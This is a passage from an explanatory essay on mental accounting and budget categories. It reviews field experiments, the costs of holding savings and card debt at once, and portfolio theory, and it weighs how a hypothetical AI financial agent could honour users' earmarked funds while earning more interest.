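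### What happened when people earmarked money

These theories explain why people might want categories. Field experiments give better evidence on whether categories help them, and the results are encouraging for light earmarks that people choose themselves.

Wicker, Dalton and van Soest, in *Mental Accounting and Cash Transfers*, studied 861 refugee households in Uganda that received monthly cash from an aid agency for seven months. From the second payment on, the control group received the cash in one plain envelope. The other households were offered the same amount split among four envelopes labelled Education, Health, Investments and Other, and 93% of them accepted. They could spend the money in any envelope on anything. Both groups were encouraged to plan and given a list of possible investments.

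A year after the payments ended, the households with labelled envelopes had invested 26% more in ways of earning money. Their income was 18% higher than the control group's, and their savings were 22% higher. They spent no more on education or health, although two envelopes had those labels. Wicker and colleagues suggest that school costs are too predictable, and medical emergencies too unpredictable, for a budget to make much difference.

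They also tested whether it matters who sets the budget. Some households chose their own split, while others started from a split recommended by aid organisations, which 96% accepted unchanged. Both groups invested more than the controls, but only the households that chose for themselves had higher income and savings. The gap between the two groups was modest, so this is only suggestive, but limits that a user accepts from ChatGPT with one click may help them less than limits they work out themselves.

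Stricter earmarks have a mixed record. For *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, Dupas and Robinson (2013) worked with 113 savings clubs in rural Kenya and surveyed 771 of their members. They encouraged everyone to save for health and set a goal. Members of some clubs also received a metal box with a padlock, the key, and a passbook in which they wrote what they were saving for. Over the next year, people with this "Safe Box" spent 66% to 75% more on preventive health products, such as mosquito nets, than people who had received only the encouragement.

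Members of other clubs received the same box without the key. A program officer kept it, and would meet the owner at the shop to open the box once they had saved enough. This "Lockbox" had no detectable effect on health spending. Nor did it help people reach their goals, whereas the Safe Box raised the share who did so by 14 percentage points, from 34%. (The gap between the two boxes is statistically clear for goals but not for spending.)

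Dupas and Robinson think the Lockbox failed because money locked away for a mosquito net is no use when a child falls ill. The results of a third arrangement fit this explanation. Some clubs' treasurers kept accounts that members could draw on for medical emergencies, and the share of members who could not afford treatment fell by about 12 percentage points, from 31%. So an earmark can help if it allows for the emergency that people fear most. An agent that refused to spend the holiday fund on an urgent medical bill would be as inflexible as the Lockbox.

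Karlan and Linden (2025) compared strict and loose earmarks more directly in *Loose knots*, a study of 136 Ugandan primary schools. Pupils at 39 schools could save for school costs in an account that paid out only in vouchers for school supplies and services. At another 39, the account had the same purpose but paid out in cash, on a day when the school held a market for supplies. The other 58 schools had no such account. In the second year, pupils deposited an average of roughly 2,900 to 3,600 shillings at the cash schools and 1,300 to 1,500 at the voucher schools.

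Test scores rose slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations, but only at cash schools that also held a meeting to explain the program to parents. Neither account improved attendance or enrolment. Pupils at schools with accounts saved more at school, but they reported saving so much less elsewhere that their total was lower than that of pupils at schools without accounts. Karlan and Linden can't explain this drop and suspect a measurement problem. If the drop is real, an agent can't conclude from a full budget category that a user is saving more, because the money may have come from the user's other savings. The agent would have to check all of the user's accounts to find out.

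Stricter accounts can work better in other places. Karlan and Linden cite an American experiment in which accounts with the harshest penalties for early withdrawal attracted more deposits. These findings may not conflict, because poor households in Kenya and Uganda have more reason than most Americans to worry about an emergency that they can't borrow for.

Soman and Cheema tested whether dividing earmarked money helped 146 construction labourers in rural India save. The men earned 670 rupees a week and had been saving less than 1% of it. Every Saturday, a social worker set aside 40 or 80 rupees of each man's wages as savings, sealed in one or two envelopes. Over 14 weeks, families with two envelopes saved 414 rupees on average, while those with one saved 241. Printing the children's photographs on the envelopes also increased savings, mainly when there were two envelopes.

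The second envelope didn't make families less likely to open one, but it protected the money left after they did. Among families with one envelope, those aiming to save 80 rupees a week saved less (211 rupees) than those aiming for 40 (269 rupees). Soman and Cheema suggest that people find it easier to keep spending once they have broken into the money. If this applies to digital categories, an agent that took $40 from the holiday fund could cost the user more than $40, because the user might stop thinking of the fund as off limits. However, the study had no group without earmarking, and it assigned families to treatments by neighbourhood and social circle, so differences between those circles could explain some of the results.

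Fewer categories are sometimes better. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes an experiment by Soman and Zhao in which households with one savings goal and an envelope saved about three times as much of their income as a control group, which saved 3.5%. Other households had three goals, and the post's title concludes that fewer goals can mean more saving. An agent should therefore probably not create many savings pots, even if it can do so instantly.

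It is less clear that earmarks work by restraining the people who make them. Dupas and Robinson found no benefit from the Safe Box for the 16% of their sample who showed present bias, but that group was too small to establish that it differed from the rest. The box clearly helped people turn down others. In a later survey, 81% of box owners said it was easier to refuse requests from outside the household if the money was in the box. About half of those who explained why said the money was for a specific goal.

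Steinert, Satish and colleagues (2022), in *Commitment or concealment?*, gave lockboxes to 1,525 residents of Indian slums and gave a randomly chosen group a zip purse as well. Six months later, those with the purse had saved 19% more but had not spent less on temptations. Karlan and Linden attribute the gain to money hidden from spouses. An agent that displayed every balance on a shared family dashboard would have revealed that money, defeating the purpose of the purse.

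Most of these people were poor and dealt in cash, and they earmarked money by putting it in physical boxes and envelopes. It is uncertain whether a budget category in a banking app has the same effect.

### Would an agent make categories unnecessary?

If an agent monitors a user's spending and helps them stick to limits, the user may no longer need budget categories to simplify decisions or prevent overspending. Categories that express a duty to someone would still serve their purpose. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the models show how it could happen.

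Ann needs caps only because she has to set her rules before she knows what kind of month it will be. An agent with access to her calendar could wait to set the savings floor, choosing $400 in a quiet month and $320 in a busy one. The planner and the doer disagree about how much to save but not about how to divide the rest, so Ann would need no caps to spend exactly as she had planned. An agent could similarly reduce the need for budgets that people fix because their attention is limited. In Kőszegi and Matějka's theory, such budgets become less rigid as attention takes less effort, and an agent can check every price and balance with almost no effort from the user.

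Neither argument is conclusive, though. The consumer in Kőszegi and Matějka's model has limited attention for her own tastes as well as for facts about the market. An agent can look up the price of a theatre ticket, but not whether she feels like going out five times this month. She would have to work that out and tell the agent, which is the effort her budget spared her.

Ann has a reason to mislead the agent. In a quiet month, the doer would rather have the $320 floor than the $400 one, and can get it by claiming the month is busy. An agent that always follows the latest instruction works for the doer and provides no discipline, but one that refuses her starts to resemble the Lockbox. An agent could also make caps more useful by helping people stick to their plans, which Galperti has to assume they do.

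The social reasons for budget categories hold up best when an agent manages the money. However well the agent budgets, a father still has a duty to his son. The agent may even weaken a category that people use to refuse requests, because "That money is for the clinic" is less convincing to a cousin who knows that the agent could release it in seconds.

Another argument for keeping categories that seem unnecessary is that users will go on spending where the agent can't see or stop them. They carry cash, use cards they never linked, and in some cases bank with companies that don't let outside agents move money. Suppose an agent merges the grocery money and the holiday fund into one balance because it can track both itself. The user then opens the banking app on a night out, sees $3,080 and buys a round for the whole table. A category the user remembers can also limit spending that the agent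 doesn't control.

Users may also want to understand their own finances, and they can't tell whether they are spending too much on food without a food category. An agent could probably track spending and adjust limits more accurately than the budgeters whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed. But if it reported only that the household was on track, the user couldn't check its work and would have little idea how to manage their money without it.

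## What does it cost a user when an agent honours the categories?

The cost of honouring a category is mostly interest. It depends on how much money is in the category, how much more that money could earn or save elsewhere, and how long it stays there. Setting aside a month's grocery money costs very little. Keeping savings while carrying credit card debt, known as coholding, can cost hundreds of dollars a year, so it is the hardest case in which to defend respecting a user's categories. But the interest overstates the loss for people who need the cash on hand, or who would run the card up again after paying it off.

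### How common coholding is and how long it lasts

Economists usually trace the coholding puzzle to a 2002 paper by David Gross and Nicholas Souleles, who documented it in credit card data. Coholding is still common. Boutros and Mijakovic (2025) estimate in *The Macroeconomic Implications of Coholding* that over 25% of American households do it. Under their broader definitions, the share stayed near a third in most surveys from 2001 to 2019, and most households that borrow on their cards also cohold. The figure depends heavily on the threshold. Greene and Stavins (2022) counted anyone with at least $100 of card debt and $100 in the bank, and found that 42% of American consumers coheld in 2019.

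Batista, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclosing the Costs of Co-holding Liquid Assets and High-interest Debt* that 23% of card users at a major bank in Australia were coholding. They followed a smaller group of coholders for 38 months. According to the version in Batista's doctoral dissertation, the typical member of this group coheld in 23 of those months, with about A$2,000 in both savings and debt, and could have saved around A$285 a year by using the savings to pay off the debt. More than a third had enough in the bank to clear their cards.

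Coholding looks much less serious in Iceland. Gathergood and Olafsson, in *The Coholding Puzzle* (2024), studied daily balances for 11,551 users of a budgeting platform. Icelanders mostly borrow through overdrafts, which cost about 13% a year at the time, while deposits earned almost nothing. 60% of these users never coheld in over two years. Among the rest, the median spell lasted nine days. The median coholder lost about $12 a year and the average loss was $47, though the top 5% lost more than $208.

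Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. The Australian group included only people who had coheld for three billing periods in a row, and a nine-day spell of coholding can make a whole month count. A salary payment also reduces an overdraft automatically, whereas card debt stays until someone pays it. Gathergood and Olafsson expect coholding to last longer on cards than on overdrafts.

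An agent should therefore check how long the user has held both balances before it calls them a problem. For the example household, coholding costs $540 over a year but only $13 over nine days.

### Why people keep savings and debt at once

One explanation, which Irina Telyukova argued for in 2013, is that people need cash for things they can't put on a card, such as rent, mortgage payments and urgent repairs. Greene and Stavins support this with payment diaries, in which more than 80% of bills by value came out of bank accounts and could not have gone on a credit card. Money held for such a bill is already committed. If an agent uses Friday's rent money to clear the card on Wednesday, it saves two days' interest but leaves the household unable to pay its landlord.

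Others may fear losing access to credit. A paid-off card can replace an emergency fund only while the lender maintains the limit, and lenders sometimes cut limits as customers repay. A household that used $3,000 of savings to pay off its card could then lose the $3,000 of credit it had freed up.

A third group of explanations involves mental accounting. In a model by Bertaut, Haliassos and Reiter, a patient spouse doesn't pay off the family's card debt because that would only give the impatient spouse more room to spend. The same could happen within one person, as with the planner and the doer. Debt can thus be part of a commitment device, an arrangement by which people limit their own later choices. An agent that paid off the card would also remove that limit.

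But mental accounting can cause coholding without restraining anyone. The Icelanders could spend from either account at any time, so keeping money in one while overdrawing the other did not reduce what they could spend. They still seemed to sort their purchases by account. Gathergood and Olafsson found that the share of gambling transactions made from overdrawn accounts was 18% above average, while the share for holidays was 6% below. People were also about 13% more likely to start a new spell of coholding on a day when they gambled. These are correlations, and the Icelandic data could not be used to test the explanations based on a need for cash.

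Some coholding may have nothing to do with categories. Vihriälä (2022), in *Intra-household Frictions, Anchoring, and the Credit Card Debt Puzzle*, found that people who regularly pay the minimum on their card, or close to it, account for 59% of coholding by individuals. They may be using the minimum on the bill as a guide to how much to pay. If so, an agent could suggest a larger monthly payment without using money the user had set aside. Vihriälä also found that couples cohold 42% more as a unit than as individuals, relative to income, so one partner often has savings while the other has debt. An agent working for only one partner can't fix that by itself.

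The simplest explanation is that people don't notice they could repay card debt with money they already have. Batista and colleagues tested this in early 2020 on 125,328 coholders, people who carry card debt while holding savings. A third received no notice. The others saw a notice in their banking app that they usually had at least $500 available to pay their card debt, and a button to pay at once. Half of these notices added that every $100 repaid would save about $20 a year, while $100 in savings earned about $1. Customers who got a notice repaid A$1,383 on average and the control group repaid A$1,364, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The customers who got a notice did pay slightly more often, so at least some of them had read it.

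Batista also reports a separate survey of 107 coholders, in which 76% said they already knew they could save money by using their savings to pay down the debt. Only 7% did not, and when the researchers explained this, all of them gave reasons to carry on as before. Common reasons included emergencies, peace of mind and "bucketing" money for particular purposes.

So an agent that points out the $540 will often tell its user something they already know. The notices were fairly weak, though. They appeared at most twice and did not give customers their own annual total, and a personal figure might work better than a general one. The experiment also ended just as the pandemic gave people a new reason to hold cash.

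Batista, Mao and Sussman offer one more reason. They predicted that coholders would prefer to pay for routine purchases by debit card, which requires money in the bank, and customer surveys and bank records supported this. In experiments, people whose preference shifted towards credit cards chose to repay more of their card debt, presumably because they no longer needed to keep as much cash for shopping. This could explain why the example household keeps its $600 of grocery money in the bank, but it is a poor explanation for a $3,000 fund that nobody plans to touch until summer.

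### What happened when a bank told 3.1 million customers to save

The reasons people give in surveys may not be their real ones. In *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?*, Medina and Pagel (2025) instead used an experiment that led people to save more, and checked whether the extra savings came from lower spending or more debt.

The experiment covered 3.1 million customers of Banorte, a large Mexican bank. For seven weeks in autumn 2019, the bank sent text messages to about 2.7 million of them, weekly or every other week, and sent nothing to a control group of about 375,000. The bank used seven different messages. One told customers to prepare for an emergency, another warned them about the cost of the holidays, and a third described the bank as "the safest money box". None mentioned debt.

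Coholding is expensive in Mexico. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Medina and Pagel report that the bank's credit cards charged 35.2% on average while its current accounts paid nothing. Even so, 13.5% of the customers who were paying card interest had kept at least half a month's income in their current account throughout the previous six months.

Most customers hardly reacted to the messages. On average, spending fell by 0.9% and balances rose by 0.6%. Medina and Pagel therefore used machine learning to predict who would respond most, based on 161 facts about each customer, such as past balances and interest payments. They made each prediction with a model trained on other customers, so that someone who happened to save a lot during those weeks would not count as responsive for that reason alone. They then measured the messages' effect on the quarter of customers predicted to respond most,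 focusing on those with credit cards.

In the published results, the most responsive customers saved 4.9% more, or $206 a month at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for what pesos can buy in Mexico. They did it by spending less, and their credit card debt did not change.

To see why this helps to separate the explanations, consider Medina and Pagel's model of someone who needs cash. This person has resources m, must keep an amount x in cash, and spends c now. They borrow whatever they are short, so their debt is b = c + x − m. They choose c to maximize

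log(c) + δ log(m − c − rb),

where r is the interest rate on the debt and δ is how much they care about the future. The solution is

c = [m − rx/(1 + r)] / (1 + δ).

If a message makes them care more about the future, δ rises and they spend less. They need no more cash than before, so they put everything they cut from spending towards the debt, which costs more than cash earns. If the message instead makes them want $100 more in cash, x rises by $100. With r at 35.2% and δ at 1, they cut spending by only $13 and borrow the other $87. Their debt should change in both cases. Models based on the fear of losing credit make the same predictions.

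In the mental accounting model, a patient self or spouse sets money aside, and the impatient one treats it as gone. If a message leads the patient one to set aside more, the impatient one spends less.

| Explanation | Effect of the message | Spending | Savings | Card debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cash, or fear of losing credit | More patience | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Need for cash, or fear of losing credit | More desire for cash | Falls slightly | Rise | Rises |
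| Mental accounting | More money set aside | Falls | Rise | No change |
| Most responsive customers | | Fell | Rose | No change |

The last row matches only mental accounting, and the estimate of no change in debt is precise. Interest charges in the 2023 draft suggest that for each peso people cut from their spending, their debt rose by no more than about 7 centavos or fell by no more than about 10. That draft put the rise in savings slightly higher, at 5.1%. The result was similar for customers already paying card interest. The "money box" message had the largest effect on saving, which also fits the idea that people want to put money out of their own reach.

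Other explanations could produce the same pattern. If a message made someone both more patient and keener to hold cash, the two effects on debt could cancel out. But they would have to cancel almost exactly for every message, since Medina and Pagel found no effect on borrowing from any of the seven. The possibility that people were just doing as they were told is harder to dismiss, because the bank asked them to raise their account balance and paying off the card would have lowered it. The mental accounting model itself predicts exactly no change in debt only in the extreme case where the impatient self ignores all of the savings and cares nothing for the future. And the results are little guide to the other three-quarters of customers, whose behaviour the messages did not detectably change.

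The 2023 draft concluded that people cohold because they mentally separate savings from debt. The published paper also concludes that the responses fit coholding for "self- or partner-control", which gives the separation a purpose. This changes what honouring the separation costs. If the customers had used the extra $206 to pay down a card at 35.2%, they would have saved about $6 a month in interest. But if they saved the $206 only because it went into a separate account, the $6 a month is what they paid to avoid spending it.

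### When clearing the card is worth it

The same reasoning applies to the example household, which loses $540 a year because its card charges 18 points more than its $3,000 holiday fund earns. That loss is plausible for a coholder. Medina and Pagel (2021) note in an earlier version of their paper that American coholders lost an average of $734 a year in 2001, based on Telyukova's figures.

Suppose the agent uses the fund to clear the card. At the end of the year, the household borrows back a share q of the $3,000 and wastes a share w of what it borrows. "Wasted" here means by the household's own lights. If it spends $100 on something that it later thinks was worth $50, it has wasted half. The household's gain from clearing the card is then

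0.18 × $3,000 − q × w × $3,000.

The gain reaches zero when q × w = 0.18. If the household wastes half of what it re-borrows, this happens once it re-borrows 36% of the money, because it then borrows $1,080 and wastes $540, which cancels the gain. The break-even point is higher where interest rates are further apart, as in Mexico.

| Share of re-borrowed money wasted | Re-borrowing that cancels the gain, example household | Re-borrowing that cancels the gain, Mexican rates |
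|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 35% |
| Three-quarters | 24% | 47% |
| Half | 36% | 70% |
| A quarter | 72% | Never |

In this calculation, re-borrowing does harm only if the household wastes some of the money, so a household that charges its planned holiday to the cleared card still comes out ahead. The calculation also counts only the extra borrowing that results from the agent clearing the card, not overspending that would have happened anyway.

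The calculation assumes that all the re-borrowing happens at the end of the year, but people with a newly cleared card may borrow sooner. If the household borrowed halfway through the year and paid 22% on the new debt, the break-even point with half wasted would fall from 36% to about 30%. The calculation also covers only one year, although a household that kept its card clear would go on saving interest, and one that filled it up again would go on paying it. It leaves out the interest-free period on new purchases, which cardholders generally lose if they don't pay their bill in full, so clearing the card completely is worth somewhat more than $540. It also leaves out the fund's value as a promise to the children and the pleasure of watching it grow.

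The biggest unknown is q, because none of these studies moved people's savings onto their cards and tracked what they did next. Boutros and Mijakovic find that coholders who receive extra income mainly use it to pay down debt in the short run, so many of them do want to owe less. However, someone who would put a bonus towards the card might still object to losing the holiday fund. An agent that directed only new money to the card would save the user less interest at first than one that also moved existing savings, but it would leave the holiday fund intact.

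The calculation also leaves out the value of cash in an emergency. If the car breaks down and the garage takes cards, the household can charge the repair to the cleared card and be no worse off than before. But it would need the cash if it couldn't put the expense on a card, or if the lender had cut its limit. Suppose such an emergency has a 10% chance of happening each year, and being without the cash would cost the household an extra $1,000 in late fees and expensive loans. The expected loss is $100, which reduces the gain from $540 to $440. If half of any re-borrowed money is wasted, the break-even point falls from 36% to 29%.

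In this invented example, a modest emergency risk doesn't justify leaving the whole $3,000 alone. Keeping $1,000 in cash and putting $2,000 towards the card would save $360 a year in interest. The household would in effect pay $180 a year in interest to keep the remaining $1,000 as insurance. That insurance is worth something only if the household would spend a holiday fund in an emergency and the agent would let it.

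### Which categories are costly to keep

The interest cost of a category depends more on the user's debts than on the category. The table applies the example household's rates to several arrangements. The grocery money arrives at the start of the month and is spent evenly, so its average balance is $300.

| Category | Alternative use of the money | Cost of honouring it for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 holiday fund earning 4% | Pay off a card at 22% | $540 |
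| $3,000 holiday fund earning nothing | Move it to an account paying 4% | $120 |
| $3,000 holiday fund earning 4% | Merge it with other savings at 4% | $0 |
| $600 a month for groceries, earning nothing | Keep a card balance at 22% lower until the money is needed | $66 |
| $600 a month for groceries, earning nothing | Keep it at 4% until the money is needed | $12 |

The expensive categories are large sums that sit for months beside high-interest debt. Even there, the $540 is the full cost only for a household that would keep the card clear and has other cash for emergencies. A fund in an account that pays nothing has a smaller cost, and the agent can remove it by moving the whole fund to a better account under the same name. (Separate investment portfolios for separate goals can be costly for a different reason, since together they may carry more or less risk than the user wants.)

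Most other categories cost the user almost nothing. A user with no expensive debt could divide savings among ten pots at the same interest rate and lose nothing. Setting aside next week's rent costs a few dollars at most, and the user needs that money in cash anyway. Labelling money by its source costs nothing unless the label changes what the user does with it. For example, keeping a $500 bonus marked "for fun" in an account that pays no interest costs $110 a year if the user owes money at 22%.

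A spending limit costs the user the difference between what the blocked purchase was worth to them and what the money buys later, rather than interest. If the agent stops a $120 grocery shop at $80, the household keeps the other $40, so the loss is usually a few dollars. It can be more if the missing food was that night's dinner and the family orders a $60 takeaway instead.

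## Can an agent keep the categories and still use the money efficiently?

An agent can often keep every category and still earn nearly all the available interest, because a category does not depend on which account holds the money. The agent can record how much belongs to each category and hold the cash wherever it earns most. This works best for savings that are sitting in low-interest accounts. It is riskier when the user also has credit card debt, because the agent has to spend the savings to pay down the debt, leaving only a promise to repay the fund.

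### Moving the money and keeping the label

Suppose a second household has three funds in ordinary savings accounts that pay 0.4%, the American average in October 2025. That average comes from a chart by the investment firm Apollo, *Many fintech companies are offering higher yields on deposits* (2025), which also lists newer competitors paying between 3.75% and 5.5%. The gap remained in October 2026, when the typical savings account still paid well under 1%, according to Money Talks News' *Bank of America's CEO Says Customers Can Get '4%+' on Spare Cash* (2026).

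The agent moves all three funds to one account at 4% and records what belongs to each.

| Category | Amount | Needed | Interest at 0.4% | Interest at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | $6,000 | Any time | $24 | $240 |
| Property tax | $3,500 | March | $14 | $140 |
| Holiday | $2,000 | July | $8 | $80 |
| Total | $11,500 | | $46 | $460 |

The household keeps every label and gains $414 a year if the balances stay level. The agent's bookkeeping is simple. It must make sure the entries add up to the money in the account, give each category its share of the interest, and subtract the tax bill from the tax entry alone when the bill arrives.

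But the $414 comes from the better rate, not from merging the funds. If the new bank offers separate named pots at 4%, the household can keep three pots and earn the same amount. Merging helps only in special cases, such as when a bank pays a higher rate on large balances. The Indian labourers with two savings envelopes saved more than those with one, so physically separating money may restrain spending in a way that separate ledger entries do not. Where separate pots cost nothing, an agent has little reason to merge them.

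The ledger also has to be stored outside the agent's memory. Otherwise, a household that cancels its subscription is left with $11,500 and no record of what the money was for.

### Having the cash in time

Keeping the totals right is not enough, because the money also has to be available when the household needs it. For every date t, the agent must satisfy

A(t) ≥ E + (all the bills due by t).

A(t) is the cash the household could access by date t, before paying anything out, and E is the money it might need without warning. The second household needs $6,000 within reach at all times, $9,500 by March and $11,500 by July.

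Suppose the agent instead puts $9,000 into a one-year certificate of deposit at 4.5% and leaves $2,500 in the savings account. The ledger still adds up to $11,500. But the household can now reach less than half of its emergency fund, and in March it is $1,000 short of the $3,500 tax bill even if it empties the savings account. The certificate would earn only $45 a year more than the savings account, and if the bank charges three months' interest for early withdrawal, the penalty is $101. An agent that checked only the total would miss the shortfall, because $11,500 is more than enough to cover the bill.

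Simple sweeping rules can fail in the same way. *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium*, a Substack essay, describes an agent that keeps $1,000 in a current account, sweeps anything above that into high-yield savings, and refills the account when it runs low. If a $1,500 rent payment goes out before the refill arrives, the household is overdrawn. Automatic transfers by the savings app Hello Digit caused overdrafts for its customers. An agent with a ledger can do better by raising the $1,000 floor a few days before each bill.

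The user's instructions matter here too. According to the website Fintech Takes, an agent can easily follow a request to move $500 from savings whenever the current account drops below $100, but it may interpret "maximize my bank account's interest income" unpredictably. The second request doesn't mention any due dates, so an agent that took it literally could buy the certificate.

The agent also can't bring money back if it moves it to a new bank that later locks the agent out. A(t) should therefore include only cash that the household could move without the agent.

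### When one category lends to another

Moving a fund to a better account can't help the first household much, since its $3,000 holiday fund already earns 4%. Its problem is the $3,000 it owes on a card at 22%. An agent could propose an internal loan, in which the household borrows from one category for another and the ledger records a repayment schedule. The household would use the holiday fund to pay off the card today, then repay the fund at $300 a month.

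| | Cash in the holiday fund | Owed to the fund | Card debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loan | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Just after | $0 | $3,000 | $0 |
| After five months | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
| After ten months | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the household would otherwise have paid the same $300 a month to the card and left the fund alone. Clearing the card would have taken a year and cost about $345 in interest. With the loan, the household avoids that interest but earns about $55 less on its savings, so it comes out roughly $290 ahead. This is less than the $540 cost of coholding for a year because that figure is based on a card balance that does not fall. The household can replace the holiday fund's missing $55 by adding it to the last repayment.

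The loan preserves the fund's purpose and target, along with a record that the household means to refill it. Some budgeters already do something similar by hand when they cut one category to cover overspending in another.

The loan puts the holiday at risk. If the agent makes the loan in December and the household leaves in July, the seventh payment brings the fund to only $2,100. The agent could avoid this by lending only what the household can repay before it leaves. Seven payments of $300 repay $2,100, so the fund should lend no more than that and keep the other $900. Lending the full $3,000 would require payments of about $430 a month.

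Even a well-timed loan depends on income that hasn't arrived yet. Suppose someone in the household loses their job after three payments, and everyday bills push the card debt back up to $3,000. The holiday fund then holds $900, and the ledger still lists $2,100 as owed to it. That $2,100 is only the household's promise to repay the fund from its own future wages, and nobody will enforce it. A single line reading "Holiday: $3,000" would match the ledger but badly mislead someone about to book flights. An agent should therefore display cash and promised repayments separately, and count a promised repayment towards A(t) only if the household could make it in a bad month.

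The loan may also weaken the habit of leaving the fund alone. Soman and Cheema thought people find it easier to keep spending earmarked money once they have broken into it. With a scheduled repayment, the household might see the withdrawal as temporary and not keep spending, or it might learn that the fund is available whenever someone has a good reason. Nobody seems to have tested which happens when an agent runs the loan.

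Some categories are poor candidates for lending even when it would save money, such as the education fund that the economist would not use for his renovation. An agent that lent from such a category without asking would be overriding the category.

### Investing for several goals at once

A household with separate long-term portfolios for retirement, education and a bequest might take too much or too little risk overall because it never considers them together. Das, Markowitz and colleagues (2010), in *Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts*, showed that under certain conditions the household loses no efficiency by keeping them separate. Harry Markowitz founded the standard approach, mean-variance portfolio theory, in 1952. In that theory, a portfolio is efficient if no other mix of the same assets offers a higher expected return for the same variance, which measures how widely returns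 spread around their average.

Das and colleagues let the investor set a limit for each account. The investor names a return H that the account should not fall below, and a probability α of falling below it that they will tolerate. The agent, or whoever manages the account, then chooses how to divide the money among the assets so as to

maximise expected return, subject to Prob(return < H) ≤ α.

If returns follow a normal distribution, the limit becomes

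expected return − k × standard deviation ≥ H,

where k depends only on α and is about 1.645 when α is 5%. The standard theory instead asks the investor for a number γ, their aversion to risk, and maximises

expected return − (γ/2) × variance.

Each pair of a threshold return H and a maximum probability α of falling below it leads to the same portfolio as some value of the risk-aversion coefficient γ. So a person who says "no more than a 5% chance of losing over 10%" has indirectly specified γ without having to know what it means.

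The example has three assets: a bond with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 5%, a lower-risk stock (10% and 20%), and a higher-risk stock (25% and 50%).

| | Retirement | Education | Bequest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Return to stay above (H) | −10% | −5% | −15% | |
| Tolerated chance of missing it (α) | 5% | 15% | 20% | |
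| Implied risk aversion (γ) | 3.80 | 2.71 | 0.88 | 2.17 |
| Bond | 54% | 38% | −79% | 24% |
| Lower-risk stock | 27% | 35% | 96% | 42% |
| Higher-risk stock | 19% | 27% | 83% | 34% |
| Expected return | 10.2% | 12.2% | 26.4% | 13.8% |
| Standard deviation | 12.3% | 16.6% | 49.1% | 20.3% |

The retirement column is easy to check, since 10.2 − 1.645 × 12.3 is −10.

The combined portfolio is efficient because of the form that the solutions take. Every account's best portfolio can be written as

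g + d/γ,

where g is the mix with the lowest possible variance, which here is 94% bonds, and d is a shift from bonds into stocks. Both are the same for every account. A cautious account moves a short way from g and a bold one moves further, but they all move in the same direction, so any average of them is also g plus some amount of d. The average here is the portfolio that an investor with a γ of 2.17 would have chosen in one go. (Someone who took a weighted average of the three γ values would get 2.99, and would invest more cautiously than the goals require.)

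The −79% in the bequest column means that this account sells bonds it doesn't own and uses the proceeds to buy stocks, a form of short selling. The family doesn't have to borrow from outside, because the bequest account in effect borrows from the retirement and education accounts. Those two accounts hold bonds worth 40% of the family's wealth and the bequest account owes bonds worth 16%, so the brokerage account holds the remaining 24%. As with the holiday fund, the lender bears a risk. On the example's assumptions, the bequest account has about a 0.5% chance each year of losing more than it holds, and the excess loss would fall on the retirement money.

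Some families would not accept that, and might forbid short selling in each account separately. The bequest account then holds a less suitable mix, and the combined portfolio is no longer quite efficient. Das and colleagues put the loss at 0.12 percentage points a year, or $120 on $100,000. When they varied the investor's attitude to risk, the Sharpe ratio (the extra return earned per unit of risk) fell by much less than 1% on average and by just under 6% in the worst case.

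Das and colleagues compare this with the cost of misjudging one's own attitude to risk. An investor whose stated γ is wrong by 20% loses 11 to 23 basis points, and one who is wrong by 30% loses 29 to 44. If people can describe what they want for each goal more accurately than their overall attitude to risk, separate accounts could leave them better off even without short selling. This is plausible, but the paper assumes it. The simulations measure the cost of the error and provide no evidence that thinking in goals makes the error smaller.

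The method lets an agent spot impossible requests. With these three assets, the highest return that any mix has a 95% chance of exceeding is about −2.3%, so no mix can satisfy a user who wants at most a 5% chance of losing money. The agent would have to ask the user to lower the threshold, accept a greater chance of missing it, or consider other assets.

### Why the estimated losses differ so much

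Sebastian Gomez-Cardona, a research director at Morningstar Retirement, reaches a much less favourable result. *The Inefficiency of Mental Accounts, Bucketing, and Goals-based Investing* reports that investing goal by goal lost efficiency in every case he examined, with losses of up to 148 basis points a year. That is $1,480 a year on $100,000, about twelve times the loss in the example where short selling is forbidden.

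The main difference is what counts as household wealth. Das and colleagues include only assets the investor can buy and sell. Gomez-Cardona adds what people can't trade, notably their debts and their human capital (the value of their future earnings). He attributes most of the loss to a mismatch between how much people have saved, how risky their earnings are and how much risk they are willing to take.

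Suppose someone has $100,000 in savings and future wages worth $900,000 today. If those wages lose 2% of their value whenever the stock market falls by 10%, they carry as much market risk as $180,000 of stocks, which is more than the person would take on by investing all their savings in stocks. A civil servant with the same savings and very secure wages could reasonably hold more stocks. But a portfolio built only to satisfy "at most a 5% chance of losing over 10%" would be the same for both. Allowing short selling doesn't fix this, because none of the separate accounts is adjusted for wages, so the combined portfolio isn't either.

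The two results are compatible. Das and colleagues show that dividing a portfolio by goal does little harm to the portfolio, while Gomez-Cardona's result concerns how well the portfolio fits the rest of a person's life. The 148 basis points figure is also the worst case among many combinations, so it isn't an estimate of what a typical household loses.

An agent may be able to avoid the larger loss, since it can often see a user's salary and debts as well as their investments. It could choose the overall investment mix with all of these in mind, then assign parts of it to each goal in the ledger. The user would keep their labels, but a goal might end up with a different level of risk from the one they had asked for, and the agent would have to explain why.

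Both results also depend on knowing each asset's expected return and risk, which in practice people have to estimate. Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2017), in *Portfolio selection with mental accounts and estimation risk*, allowed for errors in these estimates and found that, for a wide range of goals, portfolios built from mental accounts did notably better than those chosen with the standard model. Without short selling, the advantage usually remained but was considerably smaller. Mental accounts may do better because a limit on shortfalls discourages large bets on an asset whose return the investor has overestimated.

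### If millions of agents move idle deposits

The $414 that the second household gains comes largely at the expense of its old bank, which had been paying 0.4% on money it could lend at a much higher rate. In September 2026, Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* warned that Muse and similar assistants could soon move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5.0%, while the average American current account pays 0.1%.

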